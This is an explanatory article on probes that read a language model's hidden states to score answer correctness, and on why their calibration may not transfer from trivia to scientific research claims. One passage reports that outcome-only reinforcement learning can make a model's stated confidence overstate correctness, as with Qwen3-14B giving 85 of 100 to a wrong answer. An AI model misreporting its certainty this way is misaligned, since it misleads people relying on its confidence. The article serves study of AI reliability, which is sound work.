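# Transferring probe calibration from factual questions to scientific research claims

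## Probes, scores and probabilities

A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a large language model computes internally and outputs a score for how likely the model's answer is to be right. Researchers usually train probes on questions whose answers they can look up, such as trivia, or on short factual statements. A good probe's scores can serve as probabilities on that material, meaning that about 80 percent of the answers that score near 0.8 are right. Calibration transfer is the problem of whether the scores still match the real frequencies on a different kind of material. New scientific claims are the hard case because a model may state one confidently before anyone has checked it. A probe that gave trustworthy probabilities for such claims would give people who use AI for research, including AI safety research, a second assessment of each claim and help them decide what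 to check first.

### From a hidden state to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state and written h. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has 40 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 5,120 numbers. Individually, these numbers rarely have an obvious meaning. Probing works only if some weighted sum of them differs between when the model is right and when it is wrong.

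The standard probe is logistic regression. It has one weight for each number in h, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It computes the weighted sum z = w·h + b and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The sum z is called the logit, and we can calculate it from p as logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

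To train a probe one needs answers with grades. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, put about 10,000 trivia questions to Qwen3-14B, had a second language model mark each answer right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0), and saved the hidden state at the last token before the answer began. They had tried seven positions, and this one gave the steadiest results. An optimiser then looked for the w and b with the lowest average cross-entropy,

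−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

plus a penalty on large weights. Cross-entropy punishes confident mistakes heavily. A wrong answer that scores 0.6 costs 0.92, and one that scores 0.99 costs 4.6. The language model itself does not change at any point; only w and b do.

More elaborate probes seem to offer little benefit. The first ones were small neural networks, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) lists several later studies in which logistic regression did about as well. With only 600 training examples per domain, the neural networks in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) were clearly worse calibrated than the linear probes in every domain, apparently because they overfitted.

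### Why the output need not be a probability

The sigmoid keeps every score between 0 and 1, but for several reasons, answers that score 0.9 may not be right nine times in ten.

A probe's scores can be too extreme partly because the hidden state h has so many dimensions. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPTOR* that hidden states often have at least as many dimensions as there are labelled examples, and that a flat boundary can then nearly separate the two classes. If the separation is perfect, doubling the weights w and bias b leaves every training example on its correct side and lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing them. When a logit doubles from 2 to 4, the score rises from 0.88 to 0.98, although the probe has learned nothing new. A penalty on large weights stops this growth. But Gao and colleagues choose the strength of the penalty by accuracy, which depends only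 on whether each score falls above or below 0.5, so two probes with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in how extreme their scores are.

Large neural networks show something similar. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its loss further only by becoming more confident. More data does not entirely remove over-confidence. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression is over-confident even when the logistic model is exactly true and the examples far outnumber the weights.

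A probe's scores also depend on the mix of positive and negative examples in its training data. The probes in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which detect invented references, learned from equal numbers of each. This is sensible for testing whether a signal exists, because a probe cannot then look accurate by always guessing the more common class. But the scores then reflect that even split. If only 10 percent of cases in actual use are positive, and nothing else differs, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of 0.5, because the odds fall by a factor of nine, from 9:1 to 1:1.

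Some probes were not designed to produce probabilities. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, set w to the average hidden state of true statements minus the average for false ones. This direction separates true from false statements quite well, but the vector's length, which sets how extreme the sigmoid's outputs are, depends on the geometry of the hidden states and not on any observed frequency.

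### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

A probe's score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers turn out right. For example, Guo and colleagues expect 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 to be correct. Formally, P(y = 1 | p = q) = q for every value q, where p is the score and y = 1 means the answer is correct. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that this requirement is local to a distribution, so a probe is calibrated only for a particular population of answers.

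Since scores vary continuously, almost no two answers share one exactly, and in practice one sorts them into bins, say 0.0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. A plot of accuracy against average score in each bin is a reliability diagram, and perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

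The sum is over the bins b, where n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf(b) is the average score in the bin.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each probe score and its outcome, (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², and it requires no bins. Lower is better. It reflects both how well calibrated the probe scores are and how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

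AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

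For example, a probe might score 200 answers, giving 0.9 to 100 of them, of which 70 are right, and 0.6 to the other 100, of which 50 are right. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.1, and the groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average gap, 0.15. The Brier score is 0.255. The 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones form 9,600 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 3,500 pairs and ties in 4,600, so the AUROC is 0.60, with each tie counted as half.

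A method that ignores h and gives every answer the base rate, which is the overall share of correct answers (0.6), has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.240. Both are better than the probe's, but the method's AUROC is 0.5 because it scores every answer the same. ECE alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a probe. ECE also depends on the binning, because errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a wide bin. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins, and Xi and colleagues use 10.

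Real probes vary widely on these measures. On fresh trivia questions, the probe that Xi and colleagues trained for Qwen3-14B has an ECE of 0.015, a Brier score of 0.081 and an AUROC of 0.948, without further correction. The model gets 73 percent of these questions right, so always predicting 73 percent would give a Brier score of about 0.20. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) covers 16 combinations of language model and wording style in medical question answering. Its probes rank true statements above false ones well, but their average raw ECE is 0.341. A raw sigmoid output can therefore be a decent probability, given thousands of labels from the population in question, but one has to measure its calibration to know.

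### Mapping scores to probabilities

When a probe's raw score is miscalibrated, the usual remedy is to correct the score and leave the probe unchanged. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) separates estimation, which produces a score, from calibration, which adjusts the score to fit the observed accuracy. The adjustment, called the calibration mapping, is a function from score to probability, fitted on answers held out from the probe's training. Most of the literature uses one of three mappings.

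Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number T:

q = σ(logit(p) / T)

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes scores away from it. T is the only parameter, so fitting it takes few labels. But a score of 0.5 never changes, and scores above it move in the opposite direction to scores below it. If a probe's scores are too high on both sides of 0.5, temperature scaling can correct one side only by making the other worse.

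Platt scaling adds a shift:

q = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with one input, the probe's logit. Its slope a and intercept b are chosen to minimise cross-entropy on the held-out answers. (This b is separate from the b in the probe.) John Platt devised the method in 1999 for support vector machines, which output a distance from a boundary rather than a probability. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses it for support vector machine probes.

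Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the held-out answers, without assuming a formula for the curve. It sorts the answers by score and assigns 1 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. Wherever a value is larger than the next, it pools the two and gives both their average, repeating this until the values never fall. For example, if the scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the outcomes are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the second and third values are out of order, so they are pooled and the result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method can follow any rising curve, but in this example it assigns a probability of 1 to every score from 0.7 up based on only two answers.

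The mappings have the following effects in the example of the 200 answers. For simplicity, the example uses the same answers for fitting and measuring, which one should never do in practice.

| Mapping | 0.9 becomes | 0.6 becomes | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 2.7 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.231 | 0.60 |
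| Platt scaling, a = 0.47, b = −0.19 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| Base rate for every answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The probe's original scores contained the useful information, but on the wrong scale. Changing scores of 0.9 to 0.7 and scores of 0.6 to 0.5 removes the calibration error entirely, and the probe now beats the lazy method on the Brier score as well.

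Simpler mappings often calibrate better on real data. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5 to 1.3 percent, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0 percent. In the medical study, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, which is still a substantial error. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small sample. All of these methods also assume that the answers used for fitting and the answers met later come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues state outright, but a move from trivia to research claims breaks this assumption.

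### Rank invariance

The AUROC column in the table is the same for every mapping that keeps the two groups apart. Afrin and Shihab state more generally that if a mapping g is strictly increasing, the AUROC of g(p) equals the AUROC of p in every domain. For a right answer with score s and a wrong answer with score t, g(s) > g(t) exactly when s > t, and ties stay ties. AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so it doesn't change.

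A high AUROC is not evidence that a probe's probabilities are well calibrated, because any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. Recalibration also cannot fix a probe that ranks badly. In the example, the top group contains 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Recalibration can give the whole group an accurate probability of 0.7, but separating out the 30 wrong answers requires a different probe or different information.

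The exceptions are mappings that are not strictly increasing. Isotonic regression creates ties wherever it pools scores, which can change AUROC slightly. Platt scaling would reverse the order if its slope a were negative, and it maps all scores to nearly the same number when a is near zero. Afrin and Shihab ruled out negative slopes in their experiments on language models that grade other models' answers, but with 24 labelled items per fit, the slope still fell below 0.01 in a fifth of cases.

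### The data behind the early probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built one of the first datasets for this purpose, a set of 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they started from a table. They took "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from hydrogen's row, then substituted a value from another row to make the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Labelling statements this way takes almost no effort and leaves no room for dispute. Marks and Tegmark went further, deliberately using only simple, uncontroversial statements that their models very likely understood, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They wanted to study how a model represents truth without also testing how much it knows.

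The other main source was *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), a set of 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic used it to train a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. TriviaQA suited them because it has a large training set and a computer can grade the answers by comparing strings of text. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled positive and 10 labelled negative. They retrained the whole model along with the added output, so this was not strictly a probe. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

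Azaria and Mitchell also ran into the scale problem. They applied their probe, a small neural network with a sigmoid output, to 245 sentences that a language model had written. Just under half were true, but the probe scored about 70 percent of all the sentences above 0.5. The researchers then used some of the sentences to find a better cut-off, which was 0.87 for the last layer. Accuracy on the remaining sentences was 71 percent, compared with 62 percent on the full set with the old cut-off. The probe had separated true from false sentences better than the 0.5 cut-off showed, and the researchers noted that choosing a threshold properly would require some form of calibration.

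### Why compare a probe with stated confidence

Asking a language model for a probability is much easier than using a probe, but the model's training may distort the number it states. Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. Xi and colleagues note that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance gets the same reward as an error. They cite work by Kumaran in which a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would commit to an answer far better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If so, the stated number partly measures willingness to answer. A probe is trained to predict correctness, so its errors should have somewhat different causes, which makes it a useful check on the stated number.

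On the trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence has an ECE of 0.178, against 0.015 for the probe. This comparison favors the probe, which was trained on nearly 10,000 graded trivia answers, while the stated confidence had no such tuning. The probe can lose its advantage in ECE when both kinds of score are given a calibration mapping. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the best confidence signal drawn from the model's output had an ECE of 0.016 after Platt scaling, against 0.072 for the linear probe, although the probe had a slightly better Brier score (0.184 against 0.187).

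On trivia, AUROC is 0.948 for the probe and 0.825 for the stated confidence. No strictly increasing correction of the stated confidence could close that gap, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. At least on this material, the hidden state holds information about correctness that the stated confidence leaves out.

In one example that Xi and colleagues examined, Qwen3-14B was asked to name the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. It answered York and gave its confidence as 85 out of 100. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, which is still too high for a wrong answer, but would have given someone who saw both numbers more reason to check it.

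## How a change of domain breaks the mapping

A calibration mapping fitted on trivia summarises frequencies: of the trivia answers that scored about 0.8, a certain share were right. To see when that share carries over to another domain, it helps to write down what it depends on. Let π be the base rate, and let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be how common the score s is among right answers and among wrong answers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is right are

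P(y = 1 | s) / P(y = 0 | s) = π / (1 − π) × f₁(s) / f₀(s)

The factor π / (1 − π) is the prior odds that an answer is right, before seeing its score. The ratio f₁(s) / f₀(s) is how often right answers get the score s, relative to wrong answers. If a new domain changes either factor and the changes do not cancel, the old mapping gives wrong probabilities. The source is the domain that supplied the data for the mapping, and the target is the new domain.

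### Label shift, covariate shift and conditional shift

Statisticians classify changes of domain by what stays the same. Here, x is the full input (the question and the model's answer), and y is whether the answer is right.

Under label shift, the base rate changes but P(x | y) does not, so only the prior odds change in the formula. Right answers look the same in the target as in the source, and so do wrong answers. For example, deleting half of the right answers at random from a set of trivia answers would produce a pure label shift.

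Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but P(y | x) does not. If the source is half history questions and half sport questions, and the target is 90% sport, the model is as likely as before to be right on any particular question.

Under conditional shift, the relation between score and truth changes in a way that a new base rate does not explain, so f₁(s) / f₀(s) differs between source and target. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes this for a language model, the judge, that grades answers from other models. Even if the source and target questions are identical, the same grade corresponds to a different level of quality if the new system writes longer answers and the judge favors long answers.

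Most research has focused on covariate shift and label shift. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, says this is because the definitions of these two shifts determine the target distribution, given the source distribution and whatever has changed, while one can say little in general about other shifts. A move from trivia to research claims probably involves covariate shift, label shift and other changes at once.

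### Why the mapping can fail when the truth is fixed

Conditional shift can affect the calibration of factual claims, even though a fact such as Glasgow being the European City of Culture in 1990 is true whichever dataset the question appears in. If the full input x settles whether the answer is right, P(y | x) is always 0 or 1, and Tasche notes that any two distributions are then related by covariate shift. But the calibration mapping takes only one number as input, which the probe computes from the thousands of numbers in a hidden state, and many different inputs share that number.

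*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a group of people a 0.6 risk of cancer. The score is calibrated because 60 percent of the group have cancer. But the group is made up of two subgroups of equal size, and the score is wrong for both, since everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20 percent of the other do.

Suppose a probe gives a score of 0.6 both to answers about famous facts, which are all right, and to answers about obscure facts, of which 20 percent are right. In the source domain, the two kinds are equally common among answers with this score, so 60 percent of them are right. In the target domain, only one in ten is about a famous fact, so the share that is right falls to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The share falls even though the score and correctness of each individual answer stay the same.

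Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the general formula. For a score s, and with sums in place of their integrals, it is

P_t(y = 1 | s) = Σ P(y = 1 | x) p_t(x) / Σ p_t(x)

where both sums run over the inputs x that have score s, and p_t(x) is how common x is in the target. The probabilities P(y = 1 | x) are the same in both domains, but the weights p_t(x) are not.

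Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure grouping loss, which is the variation in true probability among inputs with the same score. They found it in standard vision and language networks, notably under distribution shift. Grouping loss is one of three parts of the Brier score. The others are calibration loss, which a better mapping can remove, and irreducible loss, which comes from real chance in the outcome. The trivia probe that Xi and colleagues trained had a Brier score of 0.081 and was almost perfectly calibrated. If we treat the correctness of each answer as fixed by the input, there is no irreducible loss, so nearly all of the 0.081 is grouping loss. Even this well-calibrated probe therefore gives the same score to answers that differ in their true probability of being correct, and a new domain can break the mapping by changing the mix of answers at each score.

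Tasche proved a necessary and sufficient condition for the mapping from score to probability to stay the same across domains. Suppose P(y | x) is the same in both domains, and the source covers every input that can occur in the target. Then P(y | s) is also the same for every such target if and only if the score s is sufficient, which means that in the source P(y | s) = P(y | x) for every x, so knowing the input adds nothing to knowing the score. This condition is hard to meet for claims whose truth is fixed, because P(y | x) is then 0 or 1, and the probe must never give a true claim and a false claim the same score. An imperfect probe's mapping may still transfer to a particular target if the mix of claims at each score happens to stay similar, but the theorem rules out a guarantee for all targets.

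The loss can happen even when the input is a single measurement. In one of Tasche's examples, the measurement averages 1.5 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones, and 30 percent of the source cases are positive. In the target, the measurement centres on 2.5, while P(y | x) stays fixed. Tasche then records only whether the measurement is above a cut-off, and applies the source frequencies of positive cases above and below it to the target. The estimate of the target's base rate is wrong for every choice of cut-off.

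The label shift assumption still holds when inputs are reduced to probe scores. If right answers have the same distribution of inputs in both domains, they also have the same distribution of anything computed from those inputs, including a probe's score. The same is true of wrong answers. This makes a simple correction possible.

### Correcting for a new base rate

When only the base rate changes, f₁(s) / f₀(s) is the same in both domains. We can therefore divide the source odds by the source's prior odds and multiply by the target's:

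target odds = source odds × [π_t / (1 − π_t)] / [π_s / (1 − π_s)]

Here π_s and π_t are the source and target base rates. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the rule from Bayes' theorem for any number of classes and call it well known. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, reports that a version for logistic regression goes back to at least 1979, and that credit-risk analysts like to use it to adjust default probabilities to a new expected default rate.

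Suppose a probe is calibrated on a source domain where 70 percent of answers are right, and only 30 percent are right in the target domain. If the probe gives an answer a score of 0.8, the source odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The prior odds are 7/3 in the source and 3/7 in the target, so the ratio of target to source prior odds is 9/49, or about 0.184. The corrected odds are 4 × 0.184 = 0.735, and the corrected probability is 0.735 / 1.735, or about 0.42, which means the answer is more likely wrong than right. A score of 0.9 falls to 0.62 and a score of 0.5 to 0.16. An answer needs a source score of about 0.845 to reach even odds in the target.

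The correction subtracts the same amount, here 1.7, from every answer's logit. It is Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1, so it does not change the ranking or the AUROC. A probe can need this correction without being faulty. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier, perfectly calibrated on the source, needs it after a label shift. In the paper's simulation, correcting with estimated weights restored nearly perfect calibration.

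The rule assumes that the scores were calibrated on the source and that the distribution within each class has not changed. Saerens and colleagues regard the second assumption as natural when researchers choose training examples by label alone, as in a case-control study where they recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people though the disease is rare outside the study. The same could be true of the probes for invented references, which were trained on an even split. The assumption is much harder to defend when a probe is moved from trivia to research claims. A wrong trivia answer often swaps one name for another, like York for Glasgow, while a wrong research claim may rest on a confounded experiment or a bad inference. There is no particular reason to expect a trivia probe to score both kinds of error alike.

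One can partly test the label shift assumption with some labelled answers from the target domain. Under label shift, as Tasche notes, the AUROC is the same in both domains, because it depends only on how scores are distributed among right answers and among wrong answers. If the AUROC changes by more than sampling noise can explain, the shift is not pure label shift. An unchanged AUROC doesn't confirm label shift, since quite different score distributions can have the same AUROC.

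The new base rate is often unknown, but under label shift one can estimate it from scores alone. Suppose 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones score above 0.5 in the source, and 41 percent of all answers score above 0.5 in the target. Then the target's base rate π satisfies 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.41, so π = 0.3. Saerens and colleagues propose a different method, an instance of the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm. It starts from the source's base rate, corrects every target score with the formula, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with equal classes and tested it on data with other proportions. When the true share of one class was 10 percent, their method estimated 14.7 percent, while the simpler calculation estimated 18.1 percent. Correcting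 the scores with their estimate raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 percent, close to the 94.0 percent they got with the true base rate.

These experiments varied only the class proportions, so label shift held by construction. When label shift does not hold, the algorithm still converges, but its estimate may not be the base rate. Afrin and Shihab found that the method made results worse on average when they applied it to real changes of task.

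Knowing the target's base rate exactly is also not enough. Tasche stresses that many transformations of the scores produce the right average, and that choosing between them requires an assumption about the shift. For example, a probe's scores might average 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. If the base rate falls from 0.7 to 0.3 by label shift, the average score in the target is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.5. Multiplying every score by 0.6 brings the average down to the correct 0.3, and so does the odds correction. But multiplying changes a score of 0.8 to 0.48, while the odds correction changes it to 0.42.

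### A lower bound on the calibration error

A comparison of two averages can at least expose some failures. Let q be the probability that the mapping gives an answer, and r(q) the share of target answers with that probability that are right. Afrin and Shihab define the calibration error as the average of |r(q) − q| over the target, which is ECE without the bins. They prove that for any mapping

calibration error ≥ |π_t − μ_t|

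where π_t is the target accuracy and μ_t is the mean of q over the target.

Averaged over all target answers, r(q) equals π_t, because the groups' accuracies, weighted by size, add up to the overall accuracy. The average of q is μ_t by definition, so the average of r(q) − q is π_t − μ_t. The calibration error is the average of |r(q) − q|. An average of absolute values is at least the absolute value of the average, so the calibration error is at least |π_t − μ_t|.

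The two sides are equal when all the errors have the same sign. In the earlier example of 200 answers, the mean score was 0.75 and the accuracy was 0.60, and the ECE equaled their difference, 0.15. The two sides are also equal under a pure label shift, because a new base rate moves every true probability in the same direction. In the example where the base rate falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the uncorrected scores average 0.5 in the target domain, so their calibration error is 0.2.

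Someone who knows the accuracy in both domains may be tempted to use the difference between them as a measure of how badly the mapping will fail. The bound shows what is missing. If the mapping's average output matches the accuracy on the source, then

calibration error on the target ≥ |π_t − π_s| − |μ_t − μ_s|

where μ_s is the mean output on the source. A drop in accuracy is evidence of miscalibration only to the extent that the mean output fails to drop with it. In the example, accuracy falls by 0.4 and the mean output by 0.2, which leaves 0.2. Had the mean output also fallen by 0.4, the bound would be zero, and the mapping might be fine or might be terrible.

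*Causal Judge Evaluation* uses essentially the same comparison as a test. For each new system, it checks whether outcome minus prediction averages zero. If not, it either recalibrates or reports no absolute level of quality. The test is sensible for estimating a system's average quality, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, but that cancellation doesn't help someone decide whether to trust one particular claim.

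### Two negative results

Afrin and Shihab use a small example to prove that two domains can have the same average score and accuracy but different calibration. Half the scores are 1/4 and half are 3/4. In the source, answers with score 1/4 are right a quarter of the time and answers with score 3/4 are right three-quarters of the time, so the scores are perfectly calibrated and overall accuracy is 1/2. Target A is identical to the source. Target B has the same scores in the same proportions, but answers with score 1/4 are right three-quarters of the time and answers with score 3/4 are right a quarter of the time, so overall accuracy is still 1/2.

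Both targets have the same accuracy as the source, and the scores have the same distribution. But the calibration error is 0 in target A and 1/2 in target B, where every score is off by 1/2.

The argument does not depend on target B's reversed ranking. That reversal may look contrived, and a few dozen labelled answers would probably reveal it, since the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Suppose instead that in a third target, answers scoring 1/4 are right 45 percent of the time and answers scoring 3/4 are right 55 percent of the time. Higher scores still go with more right answers and accuracy is still 1/2, but the calibration error is 0.2.

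The other result concerns methods that use labelled source data but only unlabelled target data. Afrin and Shihab imagine a target in which every answer has the same input and the same score. The answers are right with probability 1/4 in one possible world and 3/4 in another. The method receives identical data in both worlds, so it must output the same number q in both. Its errors are |q − 1/4| and |q − 3/4|, and since 1/4 and 3/4 are 1/2 apart, at least one of these errors is 1/4 or more. The best output is 1/2, which gives an error of 1/4 in both worlds. Without some assumption about the target, then, no such method can guarantee an error below 1/4. If the two probabilities are 0 and 1, the same argument gives 1/2.

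The same ambiguity can arise in more ordinary cases than a target with a single input. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. In the source, the inputs from each of two classes follow a bell curve, and the target is a mixture of the same two curves in different proportions. Label shift would produce this target, but covariate shift could too, with P(y | x) unchanged and some inputs more common. The unlabelled data fit both explanations equally well, but the classifier's error rate differs between them.

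The same ambiguity affects the probe whose source scores average 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Suppose the target scores look like a mix of 30 percent right-answer scores and 70 percent wrong-answer scores from the source. If this is label shift, 30 percent of the target answers are right, and an answer scored 0.8 has a 42 percent chance of being right. If the relation between score and truth has instead stayed the same, 50 percent of the target answers are right, and an answer scored 0.8 still has an 80 percent chance of being right. Collecting more unlabelled answers would not show which explanation is correct.

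Estimating the target accuracy first and calibrating afterwards does not help. Garg and colleagues prove that without further assumptions about the classifier, one can identify its target accuracy only if the data and the assumed kind of shift already determine P(y | x) in the target. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that a perfect method for calibrating under shift, estimating base rates or predicting accuracy would also solve the other two problems. For example, a perfect estimator of base rates, applied only to the answers with score 0.8, would return the true probability for that score. Methods for these problems can still work well in practice. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, their method predicted accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier ones, though they say it must fail on some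 kinds of shift.

### Importance weighting

The assumption that researchers most often make in order to escape these results is covariate shift. If P(y | x) is the same in both domains, labelled source answers can stand in for target answers, provided that each one counts in proportion to how much more common its input is in the target. The weight is

w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x)

where p_s(x) and p_t(x) are the densities of x in source and target. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced this approach to covariate shift in 2000. For any loss that depends on the mapping's output and the outcome, such as the squared error or cross-entropy, the average loss on the target is

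E_t[loss] = Σ p_t(x) Σ P(y | x) loss(x, y) = Σ p_s(x) w(x) Σ P(y | x) loss(x, y) = E_s[w(x) loss]

with the outer sums over x and the inner sums over y. The first step writes out the average, using the shared P(y | x), and the next replaces p_t(x) by p_s(x) w(x). Afrin and Shihab state the identity for calibration mappings. Fitting a mapping to the weighted source data, with exact weights and unlimited data, is the same as fitting it to labelled target data. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies the idea to isotonic regression and gets probabilities closer to perfect calibration on the target.

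In the example of famous and obscure facts, 50 of every 100 source answers that score 0.6 are about famous facts, and all 50 are right. The other 50 are about obscure facts, and 10 of them are right. The target proportions are 10 percent famous and 90 percent obscure, so the weights are 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for famous facts and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for obscure facts. The right answers have a total weight of 50 × 0.2 + 10 × 1.8 = 28 out of 100, so the weighted frequency is 0.28. This is the correct probability in the target, and the calculation used no target labels.

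The weights here depend on whether a fact is famous, which the score does not show. If we had computed them from the scores alone, all 100 answers would have had the same weight, and the estimate would have stayed at 0.6. Importance weighting corrects for a lossy score only if the weights use the information missing from the score.

In practice, one has to estimate the weights, commonly by training another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its training data contains equal numbers of each and it gives an input probability c of coming from the target, the estimated weight is c / (1 − c). Inputs with c = 0.9 and c = 0.1 therefore get weights of 9 and 1/9.

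All of this requires overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Otherwise p_s(x) is zero for some inputs where p_t(x) is not, and the weight is undefined there. Reweighting trivia questions therefore cannot provide evidence about claims that are unlike any trivia question. Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square, where the label is positive in the upper half and negative in the lower half. All source points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and all target points lie in the other two. The rules "upper means positive" and "left means positive" both classify every source point correctly, but on the target the first is always right and the second is always wrong. Neither the labelled source data nor the unlabelled target data gives a reason to prefer one rule over the other.

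Thin overlap is also a problem because it gives a few source answers very large weights. Suppose that among 1,000 labelled answers, 10 have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a standard measure of how much information remains, and here it is about 39. One remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots increases the effective sample size to about 597, but the weights then correct only part of the shift. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best power depends on factors not known in advance, including how severe the shift is and how accurate the estimated weights are.

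Overlap is a strong assumption for inputs as rich as hidden states. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, studied the same requirement in comparisons of treated and untreated people. They proved that as the number of measurements grows, overlap forces the average difference between the two groups' means towards zero, unless the measurements are strongly correlated. The numbers in a hidden state may be correlated enough that this result doesn't apply. The paper also gives a condition that is easier to check. If every input has at least a probability η of coming from either group, no classifier can tell the groups apart with an accuracy above 1 − η. So if a classifier separates trivia from research claims 99 percent of the time, η is at most 0.01, and with groups of equal size some weights must be at least as extreme as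 99 or 1/99. If the classifier separates them perfectly, η is 0 and there is no usable overlap.

Describing the inputs more coarsely can restore overlap, but it tends to break the covariate shift assumption. Two sets of text that differ in every detail may look alike if one records only their length and reading difficulty. This description is another lossy summary, so P(y | length, difficulty) can differ between the domains even when P(y | x) is the same in both. Adding enough detail to make covariate shift plausible again tends to remove the overlap.

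When importance weighting fails on real data, the cause is hard to identify. Afrin and Shihab list four possible causes: a real change in P(y | x), a lack of overlap, badly estimated weights, and too little data or too much regularisation. In their experiments on changes of task, a classifier that read the question text typically separated source from target perfectly, so they attribute the failure to a lack of overlap, at least for that representation of the text.

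## Whether a probe still ranks right above wrong in a new domain

Recalibration cannot repair a bad ranking, so it helps in a new domain only if right answers there still tend to score higher than wrong ones. If right and wrong answers had the same distribution of scores, a calibrated mapping would have to give every answer the same probability, the base rate of right answers, which would not help anyone choose which claims to check.

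Anyone applying a frozen probe (one that isn't refitted) to a new domain should therefore measure its AUROC there before recalibrating it. A rough measurement needs few labels. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, a probe whose true AUROC is 0.7 will usually score between about 0.6 and 0.8, and one that ranks answers at chance will usually score between about 0.4 and 0.6.

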